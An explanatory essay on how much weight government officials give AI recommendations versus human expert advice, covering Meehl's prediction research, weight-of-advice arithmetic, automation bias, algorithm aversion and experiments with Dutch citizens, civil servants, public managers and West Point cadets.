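# Whether AI recommendations count as one more opinion beside expert advice in government decisions

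## What it means to treat AI advice as one opinion among several

Government agencies use software to help decide how much support a job seeker gets, whether a defendant waits for trial in jail, which restaurant an inspector visits next and when to order people out of a hurricane's path. In most of these cases, the software produces an AI recommendation, meaning a score, forecast, ranking or written proposal, and an official reads it and makes the decision. Officials have discretion, the freedom to decide a case on their own judgement. They usually also hear from people, particularly subject-matter experts, whom they consult because of their training or experience in the field. Most of the software researchers have studied in government offices is statistical and uses records of past cases to calculate a number for a new one. Language models, which can produce advice in prose with arguments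 for it, arrived later.

A caseworker at a job centre might have to decide how much help to offer a newly registered job seeker. The caseworker has a case file, a careers adviser's assessment that this person will find work quickly, and an algorithm's score that points to long unemployment. How much the score should count depends on what kind of thing it is, and people have taken four different views on that.

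### Four views of the score

An AI recommendation could be one more opinion, which the caseworker weighs on its merits like any other. The human adviser and the algorithm draw on different information and make different mistakes, so someone who listens to both should do better than someone who listens to only one. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) describes a trial of this approach by the public employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. In a randomly chosen half of their cases, caseworkers saw a statistical prediction of how long the job seeker would be out of work. The service offered the prediction as a "second opinion" and left the final say with the caseworkers. The phrase is also common in medicine, but it doesn't settle how much expertise to credit the AI with. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*,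 a 2025 interview study of clinicians who check skin for melanoma, some likened the AI to a colleague with more expertise, some to a peer and some to a colleague with less.

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, thought a statistical prediction was better evidence than an opinion. His 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared experts' judgments with simple formulas applied to the same facts, and the formulas were nearly always at least as accurate. On this view, the caseworker should treat the adviser's note as the weaker of the two documents.

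Others think the score is less than an opinion, because software cannot answer for what it produces. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that asserting something is an action that only a moral agent, someone whom others can hold responsible, can perform. A careers adviser who writes that a client will soon find work has to defend that claim if challenged, but an algorithm does not. Its output can therefore justify a belief or an action only where some person accepts responsibility for it. A patient in *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death*, a 2024 interview study, similarly said that a second opinion has to come from another person, and that what the software produces is "just data", like a reading from a heart monitor. Cardiologists are right to act on heart monitors, though, because somebody has tested them. The argument gives a good reason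 for someone to vouch for the score, but it doesn't show how much the score should count once someone does.

Finally, the score may in practice be the decision, even if the rules assign the decision to a person. A caseworker with a full waiting room may just do what the score implies. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as a decision where a lender draws heavily on it. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht (2025) argues that decision aids of this kind erode expertise and take discretion from people, such as doctors and judges, who often consider benefits that no statistical evaluation captures.

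These views conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. Meehl's concerns accuracy, Sparrow's concerns who answers for a claim, and Recht's concerns what happens in offices. Someone could hold that the score is the best evidence available, that a named person must answer for using it, and that tired officials will accept it without checking anyway. The "one more opinion" view needs the most development, since it requires the caseworker to consider the score but gives no guidance on how much it should count.

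### Meehl's argument and its limits

The oldest study in Meehl's collection is a 1928 study of parole in Illinois by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. For each parolee, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as the type of offence and the previous record, were favourable. Recht compares the results with those of two prison psychiatrists. Among the men each expected to succeed on parole, the count was right 86% of the time and the psychiatrists 85% and 80%. Among the men each expected to fail, the count was right 51% of the time and the psychiatrists 30% and 51%. So a tally that a clerk could do on paper roughly matched the better psychiatrist on each question. It also covered every man, whereas the psychiatrists left a sizeable fraction of cases undecided, as Grove and Meehl (1996) point out in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic)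 Prediction Procedures*.

Most later studies had similar results. Grove and Meehl gathered 136 of them, covering medical diagnosis, success in training, parole violation, bankruptcy and much else. They counted a study as favouring the formula or the expert only if the gap was big enough to matter, for example 60% of predictions correct against 50%. By that test, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the expert. In most of the studies, the experts saw everything that went into the formula and more. Their experience and professional training made almost no difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full statistical write-up, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

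This is an impressive record, but the formula and the experts tied in nearly half the studies. Grove and Meehl would count the ties for the formula because it is usually cheaper, but an agency that already employs the expert for other reasons might disagree.

Recht thinks the result is true almost by definition. Anyone who predicts from recorded data alone has to make the same prediction for everyone whose data are identical. If predictions are graded by their average score, the best prediction for each such group depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group. For example, if 30 of 100 job seekers with the same data stay unemployed for a year, the forecast with the best average Brier score is 0.3. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the person stayed unemployed, 0 if not). A table of past rates provides that forecast if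 the future resembles the past, and an expert who uses the same data can at best match it.

An expert can predict better than a statistical table by noticing something that is not in the data. In Meehl's example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Meehl did not deny that experts notice such exceptions, but he wanted someone to count how often they are right when they claim to have found one, and to ignore them if the table still predicts better.

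The argument therefore applies to questions with few possible outcomes, machine-readable facts, and success that people judge on average. Predicting how long a job seeker will be out of work fits this description fairly well, but deciding what would help them find a job doesn't, and Meehl thought expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions. Formulas also become less accurate over time because the people they describe change faster than agencies update them. Job seekers, moreover, care about their own case rather than the average.

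Practitioners often respond that they use both formulas and expert judgment. Grove and Meehl objected that when a formula predicts an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant, so somebody has to ask which method is right more often. This is a good reply to people who say they use both and then follow their instincts, but a weaker one to people who combine the two predictions by a fixed rule. Grove and Meehl themselves allow a formula to include an expert's rating as one input. Anyone who combines predictions this way must then decide how much weight to give each.

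### Measuring how far an official moves

Psychologists who study advice use a simple measure. The weight of advice is the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the person moves after hearing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the caseworker expects a job seeker to need 100 days to find work, the algorithm predicts 200, and the caseworker then settles on 130. The caseworker has moved 30 of the 100 days toward the algorithm's prediction, so the prediction has a weight of 0.3. The weight would be 0 if the caseworker ignored the algorithm and 1 if they adopted its number.

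A weight of 0.3 is about normal for advice from another person. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) put the usual range at 30 to 35%. They regard this as too low, because people who get advice from one randomly chosen peer would generally be more accurate if they gave the peer's estimate and their own equal weight.

An office can calculate the measure only if officials write down an estimate before they see the score. The measure is undefined when the advice matches that first estimate. It also suits quantities such as days or probabilities better than yes-or-no decisions. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers usually count overrides, which are decisions that depart from the AI's recommendation.

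### The weight the advice deserves

Some arithmetic gives a benchmark for whether the caseworker should have moved further than 130. Suppose that neither the caseworker nor the algorithm is biased, meaning that each one's errors average zero. Let h be the typical size (root-mean-square) of the human's errors, and a the typical size of the AI's. Let r be the correlation between their errors, which measures how much they tend to be wrong on the same cases and in the same direction. At r = 0 their errors are unrelated, and at r = 1 they rise and fall together.

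If the caseworker puts a weight w on the AI and 1 − w on the first estimate, the average squared error of the blend is

(1 − w)²·h² + w²·a² + 2·w·(1 − w)·r·h·a

which is smallest when

w = (h² − r·h·a) / (h² + a² − 2·r·h·a)

The table is for a caseworker who is typically off by 40 days and an algorithm that is typically off by 30. It shows the best weight on the algorithm at three levels of correlation between their errors, and the typical error in days with that weight, an even split, or the example's weight of 0.3.

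| Error correlation | Best weight on the AI | Error at best weight | Error at 0.5 | Error at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 24.0 | 25.0 | 29.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 28.8 | 30.4 | 33.4 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 30.0 | 32.8 | 35.3 |

When the errors are unrelated, the blend is off by only 24 days, compared with 40 for the caseworker and 30 for the algorithm. The caseworker's estimate is well worth including even though it is the less accurate of the two. It contributes less as the correlation r rises, and nothing when r equals a/h, here 30/40 or 0.75. At that point the caseworker would do best to adopt the algorithm's number. Above it, the formula gives the algorithm a weight greater than 1, which would mean moving past the algorithm's estimate, and I doubt any agency would want its staff to try that.

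An even split is right only when the two estimates have errors of the same size. Using the wrong weight sometimes matters little. If the errors are unrelated, an even split adds only one day of error. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the even split is off by 30.4 days, slightly worse than ignoring the caseworker's estimate.

Logg and colleagues use benchmarks that fit this arithmetic. A randomly chosen peer is on average as accurate as the participant, so the peer's advice should get a weight of 0.5. For an algorithm that averaged the guesses of 314 people, they set the benchmark at 1, because averaging cancels most of the individual error. Participants who were told their advice came from such a peer gave it a weight of 0.24, while those told it came from such an algorithm gave it 0.34. The algorithm's advice got more weight than the peer's but fell much further below its benchmark.

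Giving each opinion equal weight does no better than splitting the difference. Suppose three experts are each typically out by 40 days, and their errors correlate at 0.5 because they trained in similar places and read the same file. Their average is typically out by about 33 days. If an algorithm is typically out by 30 days and its errors are unrelated to theirs, the most accurate weighted average gives it a weight of 0.54, more than all three experts together. An official who treats it as one opinion among four gives it a weight of 0.25.

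It matters a great deal here whether the caseworker and the algorithm tend to make the same errors, which is hard for an outsider to guess. Fribourg's algorithm used the caseworkers' own ratings of each job seeker's motivation and self-confidence, alongside administrative records, so a caseworker who misread someone's motivation could skew both estimates in the same direction. But a caseworker may also have information the algorithm lacks. If they know that a job offer is already in the post, then, as with Glotz's broken leg, the algorithm should get almost no weight for that client, whatever weight it deserves on average.

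An official also needs to know roughly how large the errors are, and people learn that from results. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions, discuss five of them with an adviser by text, and then answer again. In most of the experiments, the advisers were language models instructed to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the consistently right models 67% of the time and the consistently wrong ones 21%. When they didn't see it, the consistently wrong models persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right ones 38%. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions, and participants had only five conversations in which to judge an adviser. But many officials have even less evidence.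 A job centre may wait a year to learn whether a prediction was right, and a court that jails a defendant never finds out what that defendant would have done if released.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and selective adherence

Automation bias means following a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or without looking for any. The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues studied it in the 1990s with a simple flight simulator. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, she describes how 80 students watched gauges and a map and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right.

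On six of the 100 events the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, against 0.18 for students who had only the gauges. On another six the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though they estimated the aid's reliability at around 82%, below its actual 94%. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the result as a warning about cockpit design. Yet the students with the aid got more events right overall, about 89 in 100 against 84, because the aid prevented more errors than it introduced.

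A caseworker shows automation bias when they fail to check the algorithm's number, or keep using it after a check has found a problem. A high weight alone is not enough to show this bias. In the bottom row of the table, a caseworker who adopts the algorithm's number every time is right to do so.

The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is known to be more accurate than the alternative. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the name and reported five studies with statistical models. In one, participants played admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done. Some first made 15 practice forecasts and saw their own errors and the model's. Then everyone chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less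 likely to choose it, even though the human forecasts had 15 to 29% more error. The same happened in a task about airline passengers, where the human forecasts had 90 to 97% more error. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Seeing a person make larger mistakes than the model's did not consistently reduce confidence in the person.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output, even slightly. This matters for government, where officials nearly always keep the right to adjust or override it.

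Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 paper who had not yet seen the model err either preferred it or were indifferent, so the paper does not show that people dislike algorithms in general, despite its reputation. In their own experiments, Logg and colleagues gave everyone identical advice and changed only the label. In one, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then read that either an algorithm or other people had estimated 163 pounds (he weighed 164). They gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 academics to predict the result of a similar experiment, the academics on average expected the reverse.

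Seventy people who worked in US national security made forecasts alongside 301 members of the public. Unlike the public, they heavily discounted advice from both people and algorithms, which made them less accurate than the public when the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm. A low weight on AI advice may therefore reflect distrust of algorithms or the way experienced people treat all advice, and only a comparison with human advice can show which. Experiments that make this comparison with public officials have mostly found little difference.

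Newer studies of the general public also give mixed results. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants trusted language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, although the human advisers were other participants, not experts. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which pools 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments, finds a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), Qin, Zhou and colleagues pooled 163 studies to look for what determines whether people favour or avoid AI. According to MIT Sloan's 2025 summary, people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and the task does not call for individual treatment. That test is hard to apply to job centres and courts, which handle cases in bulk but owe each person individual consideration.

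Selective adherence means following advice mainly when it fits one's existing beliefs, including stereotypes. A caseworker who thinks older job seekers don't try hard might accept predictions of long unemployment for them but dismiss the same predictions for young people. An average can hide this pattern. If the caseworker gives the algorithm a weight of 0.6 in half the cases and 0 in the other half, the average is 0.3, the same as for a colleague who moves 30% of the way toward the algorithm's prediction in every case.

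## Experiments giving officials the same advice from an AI or a human

A caseworker may pay little attention to an algorithm's prediction because software produced it, because it was a bare number, or because earlier predictions were wrong. A careers adviser's opinion differs from the prediction in more than its source. It comes in prose and may mention things that are in no database, and the caseworker can ask the adviser about it. To test whether the source itself matters, researchers follow Logg and colleagues in giving everyone the same advice and randomly labelling it as coming from an algorithm or from a person, in this case a human expert. If the groups are large enough, any real difference in how often they follow the advice comes from the label.

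Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, point out that earlier studies of risk scores in American courts did not compare AI advice with the same advice from a human. Those studies compared people who saw a score with people who saw no advice, so a human consultant's score might have influenced decisions just as much. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also think a test of automation bias has to include evidence against the advice, because someone who follows uncontradicted advice may simply agree with it.

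These experiments show only whether people treat the same advice differently when it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. In practice, algorithms and experts seldom give the same advice. The experiments don't show whether people give either source the weight it deserves, because officials who ignored both would show no preference for either.

### Three teachers and two contracts

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked ordinary citizens to make a realistic government decision. Participants read about three teachers finishing a trial year and chose one whose contract the school would not renew. Citizens can face such decisions in the Netherlands, where school boards decide which teachers to employ and parents and other local volunteers can sit on the boards.

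For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a human resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her performance. One evaluation was positive, one mixed and one negative, and the scores were 4, 6 and 8. The researchers never gave the 4 to the teacher with the negative evaluation, so following the score meant dismissing someone the officer had rated higher than another teacher. Half of the participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and half that consultants had. Everyone read that the scores predicted performance with 95% accuracy. The algorithm was fictional, but the researchers had in mind the case of Sarah Wysocki, a teacher in the United States who lost her job over an algorithm's score despite a good record.

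The table gives the share of participants who followed the score, meaning that they ended the contract of the teacher with the 4.

| Study | Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2020) | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 (March 2020) | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 (February 2021) | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The label made almost no difference among citizens. The studies would have detected a strong tendency to defer to algorithms, but they might have missed a weak one. When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc calculated how large an effect the first study could detect, they assumed that about 30% of people would follow the human experts. Only 11.9% did, which made the comparison less precise than planned. The result is compatible with about 7% to 18% of people following the algorithm. Pooling the two samples of citizens narrows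 this range to roughly 8% to 15%.

About 80% of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation, which is why so few followed the score. In the first study, they dismissed the teacher with the algorithm's lowest score 11.5% of the time and the teacher with neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation 11.2% of the time, so a low score from the algorithm had almost no effect. The consultants' score had slightly more effect, with corresponding figures of 11.9% and 7.1%. Participants did treat the two sources alike, but mostly by setting both aside in favour of a colleague's description of the teacher.

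If participants believed the 95% accuracy figure, they should have given the score far more weight, since they had no such figure for the human resources officer. But they may not have believed it, and it's hard to know what 95% accuracy would mean for a score out of ten. The experiment is good evidence that the word "algorithm" does not by itself make people give up their own judgement. It is weaker evidence about offices where staff have watched a system get things right for years.

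### A surname and a scandal

The second study also tested selective adherence. For about half the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, instead of a typical Dutch surname. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score when it counted against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.6% when it counted against a teacher with a Dutch name.

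This result is troubling but fragile. The percentages correspond to about 47 people in one group and 35 in the other, and the difference passes the usual threshold for statistical significance only in a one-sided test. The researchers justify that test on the grounds that they predicted the direction beforehand. They had also expected the pattern to be stronger for algorithms, because people might feel freer to act on a prejudice when a score looks neutral. Instead, the share rose more with the consultants' score, from 6.2% for a Dutch name to 12.9% for El Amrani, than with the algorithm's score, from 10.6% to 11.6%, though the study was too small to tell these two increases apart. It suggests that replacing a human adviser with an algorithm won't eliminate selective adherence, and gives no reason to think it makes the problem worse.

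The Dutch childcare benefits scandal peaked before the researchers could repeat the experiment with civil servants. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm, with nationality as one of its criteria, to select benefit applications for employees to check by hand. The authorities wrongly accused large numbers of families of fraud, disproportionately those of foreign descent, and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. Some of the families went bankrupt or broke up. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

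A person reviewed the flagged applications, a safeguard people often propose for such systems, but this did not protect the families. According to the Dutch data protection authority, both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see the affair as a real instance of selective adherence. That seems plausible, but if the officials were already inclined to suspect these families, we can't tell from the outcome how much of the harm came from the weight they gave the algorithm.

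The third study went out to civil servants in February 2021, a few weeks after the resignation, and this time the label mattered. The civil servants followed the algorithm's score 4.8% of the time and the experts' score 8.6% of the time, so the odds of following the algorithm were about half as large (an odds ratio of 0.54). They were also less likely to follow a low score for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher than for the Dutch one (5.0% compared with 8.3%), whether it came from the algorithm or the experts.

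A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when the survey asked for an example of government using algorithms. Among the 498 who said they had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the experts, a difference that could be due to chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that the civil servants were reacting to the scandal and had no settled dislike of algorithms. This is probably right, although people who follow such news may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and there is no sample of civil servants from before the scandal to compare them with. The reversal on ethnicity is harder to interpret. The civil servants may have become more alert to discrimination, or they may have wanted to look fair in a survey that came from a government-owned research panel.

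The civil servants were also unrepresentative of the Dutch public service. Their average age was 55, and 29% were women, compared with 42% in the service as a whole. All of them faced the version of the task in which the teacher with the lowest score had the best written evaluation, whereas half of the citizens had an easier conflict to resolve. This difference may partly explain why participants followed the advice less often in the third study than in the second. It does not explain the gap between how often civil servants followed the algorithm and how often they followed the experts, since both groups had the same task.

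### Public managers as recruiters

In a later experiment on hiring, public managers gave AI and human advice equal weight on average. Keppeler, Borchert and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making*, asked 538 managers to make four assessments each, with advice from an AI or from a person. The managers may have given the AI's advice more weight than the human's when the researchers reminded them that discrimination in hiring is illegal.

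The words "may even" matter because they present the preference for AI as a possibility, while the main result in the published abstract is equal weight. In a 2024 preprint of the same work, Keppeler and colleagues wrote without qualification that reminded managers "prioritize AI advice over human advice", and the abstract didn't mention equal weight. The journal has since issued a correction to the published article, but the notice does not describe the change, so it is unclear whether it affects these results. The preference for AI after a reminder is at most a lead for further research.

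If the effect is real, it contrasts with the result for the Dutch civil servants, who also had discrimination on their minds but trusted the algorithm less. One possible explanation is that the Dutch officials had just read about an algorithm that used nationality as a criterion, whereas a reminder about hiring law may make managers worry about human prejudice, including their own. They could then see AI as protection against an accusation. The wish to avoid blame might therefore raise or lower officials' trust in AI at different times.

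People also gave AI and human advisers roughly equal weight in an experiment outside government. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, a 2026 forecasting experiment, estimated how much a single adviser contributed to people's final forecasts. The weight was 0.65 for a company's AI, 0.55 for a personal AI and 0.55 for a human expert, but the margins of error overlap so much that the three could well be equal. All three are above the usual weight for advice, about 0.3, although a measure closer to the standard weight of advice gave lower figures of 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the human expert.

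Whether people are swayed more by AI or human advice can depend on the task. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021), more people changed their answers to questions about art, cities and census data when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI, but advice labelled as human prompted more changes when the task was to recognise sarcasm. People seem to trust software more on facts and other people more on tone. Judging a job applicant or a teacher seems to involve both, which may be why neither label has more influence in those experiments.

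### Ensembling and prejudice

Ensembling means having a person and an AI judge the same case separately and then combining their judgements. In government, an AI usually does one part of the work instead, such as calculating a risk, and passes the result to an official who does the rest. That division makes sense when each is clearly better at its own part. Choudhary et al. (2023), in *Human-AI Ensembles*, argue that combining judgements can also be useful when neither has a clear advantage, and even when neither is good enough alone. Keppeler and colleagues think many public decisions, including hiring, are like this.

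Their other study compared how public managers and an AI assessed 695 profiles of real job candidates who differed in gender and ethnicity. The exploratory results indicate that combining the two assessments may reduce ethnic bias. The preprint had 2,000 candidates, so the published version of this claim also rests on less evidence.

Combining deals with prejudice less reliably than it deals with random mistakes. The earlier formula for the best weight assumed that neither the person nor the AI is biased. If they are, and the AI gets a weight of w, the bias of the blend is simply

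(1 − w) × the person's bias + w × the AI's bias

If managers rate minority candidates 6 points too low on a 100-point scale and the AI rates them 2 points too high, averaging the two ratings leaves those candidates 2 points too low, a large improvement on the managers' ratings. But if the AI has learned from past hiring decisions and rates the same candidates 4 points too low, the average is 5 points too low. It is then fairer than the managers' ratings but less fair than the AI's, because biases in the same direction don't cancel the way unrelated random errors do.

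An agency would therefore need to know which groups its AI favors before it could expect ensembling to make hiring fairer. It can compare how the AI and its managers score candidates from different groups, as Keppeler and colleagues did. Learning whose scores are right is harder, because the agency never sees how the people it rejected would have performed.

### When two judges are worse than one

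In the largest body of evidence on combining people with AI, the combination did worse on average than whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 and found a shortfall of 0.23 of a standard deviation. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated successor that adds new experiments as they appear, puts it at 0.35.

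The combinations did beat humans working alone, by 0.64 of a standard deviation. This comparison may matter most to an agency that doesn't intend to let the AI decide by itself. But it also makes a mediocre arrangement look good, since an AI that is much better than the staff will improve their decisions even if they waste half of its advice.

The meta-analysis's average combines two opposite results, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports separately. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat the people by 0.46, but where the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. People who are good at a task may also be able to tell when the AI is right, while people who are worse than the AI may override it when it is right. This split could also explain why the shortfall has grown, since more experiments will fall into the group where adding a person worsens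 the result as AI improves. However, the two estimates of the shortfall are close enough that the growth could be due to chance.

These results are consistent with the calculation in which a less accurate caseworker still improves on the algorithm, because that calculation gave each estimate its best weight. In most of the pooled experiments, a person saw the AI's output and judged how much weight to give it before deciding. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* gives the example of a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading when it wasn't.

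People might learn to use AI advice better. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines all 74 studies in the meta-analysis and finds that most overlooked features that would help participants learn, such as telling them how their decisions had turned out. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in the studies that provided this feedback. AI explanations were associated with good results when participants also got feedback, and with bad results when they didn't. This evidence is only suggestive, because the original studies were not designed to test feedback. But it fits what Jones and colleagues found about people who never saw the right answers, and it is worrying for courts and job centres.

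### Keeping the judgements apart

If officials go wrong when they try to tell good advice from bad, an agency could stop asking them to do it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested one alternative in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI judge a case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides between them.

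Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure using more than 41,000 human judgements from earlier experiments. The topics included skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake videos, hotel reviews and, closest to government, whether a defendant would be arrested again. The procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets. The improvement ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45.

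The gain comes from cases where the AI and the first person disagree. In 21% of all cases, the AI disagreed with the person and was right. People who saw the AI's advice adopted it in 34% of these cases, while an independent second person sided with the AI in 71%. In another 13% of all cases, the AI disagreed with the person and was wrong. People who saw its advice kept their own answer in 80% of these cases, while the second person rejected the AI's answer in 47%. The procedure therefore gains about 8 percentage points from cases where the AI is right (21 × 0.37) and loses about 4 from cases where it is wrong (13 × 0.33), roughly in line with the pooled result.

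The independent procedure works because the AI was right 77% of the time, not because the second person is good at catching its mistakes. People who saw the AI's advice caught more of those mistakes than the second person did. An agency that cares mainly about average accuracy should prefer the independent procedure, but one that fears a particular kind of AI error, such as a false accusation of fraud, might not. The procedure also takes more staff time, because it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

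There is a point at which the AI would do better alone. Let p be the chance that a person is right and q the chance that the AI is, and assume that everyone's mistakes are independent. The procedure gives the right answer if the first person and the AI are both right, or if exactly one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one. The chance of this is

p·q + p·(1 − q)·p + (1 − p)·q·p

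If people are right 70% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time, the procedure is right 83% of the time, better than either alone. It beats the AI alone only while the AI's accuracy, q, is below p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), where p is each person's accuracy. That limit is about 84% for people who are right 70% of the time, but only 69% for people who are right 60% of the time. Adding the less accurate group to an AI that is right 80% of the time lowers accuracy to 74%. Real mistakes are not independent, because some cases are hard for everybody, so the benefit in practice will usually be smaller.

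In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that combining human and AI answers gave only a small gain over the AI alone. They used the AI's confidence to decide whether it or the humans should answer each question, which raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and the humans right on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect division of the questions could not have gained more than that. The AI was also about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions the humans should answer. On questions where the AI had low confidence, showing people its two best answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of that improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions, and little from their catching the AI's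 errors.

These results weaken the case that officials generally give AI and human advice equal weight, as the hiring managers did, though Keppeler and colleagues chose a task where neither the manager nor the AI is clearly better.

### Cadets and an unidentified aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied decisions that allowed less time to think than those about teachers' contracts and job applications. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. The cadets learned to recognise the aircraft by wing and tail shape and practised on five. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more, with parts of the aircraft hidden.

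After most of the cadets' answers, a team member offered an identification, and the cadets could change their own. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, taken from an earlier survey of the public in nine countries.

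The table shows how often each group changed its answer, by who gave the advice and how well tested the adviser was.

| Group | AI | Human analyst | Extensively tested | Still in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets (2025) | 6.5% | 6.1% | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| Members of the public (2022) | 12.1% | 11.1% | 11.7% | 11.4% |

Neither group distinguished much between the AI and the analyst. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had a good testing record, but the young members of the public did not respond to testing. If AI advice is one more opinion to weigh on its merits, the cadets treated it roughly as they should, because they went by the evidence of quality rather than the kind of adviser.

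The switching rates in the table may be too low. Elsewhere the same paper reports overall switching of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, about twice as high. The table probably gives the rates for each source as shares of all rounds with advice, rather than of the rounds with that adviser. Correcting for this would double every rate but leave the comparison between AI and human advice unchanged.

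In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, Kahn and colleagues also counted the public as following wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These are shares of all trials, including those where the AI was right. Among trials with wrong advice, and after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the estimates are 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets. The researchers attribute the difference to the cadets' military education and training with AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

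Other differences between the groups could also explain the gap. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used AI. The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. Kahn and colleagues also report errors only for advice from the AI. Without the matching figure for a mistaken human analyst, the 18% could reflect automation bias or a general willingness to listen to a teammate.

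Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high. They describe the trials as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the percentages for the public are based on 1,592 trials, and 702 people with five easy rounds each, and AI advice in a little under half of them, would have received only about 1,580 pieces of AI advice in total, whether or not it contradicted them. The 45% therefore probably includes many people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

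The full survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People switched their answers most often for the human analyst when the adviser had been through extensive testing, but more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing. They may assume that even an unfinished algorithm has some competence, while a trainee analyst might have none. An experiment that used only one level of testing would have found a preference for either humans or AI, depending on the level, and one that averaged over both could have found no preference.

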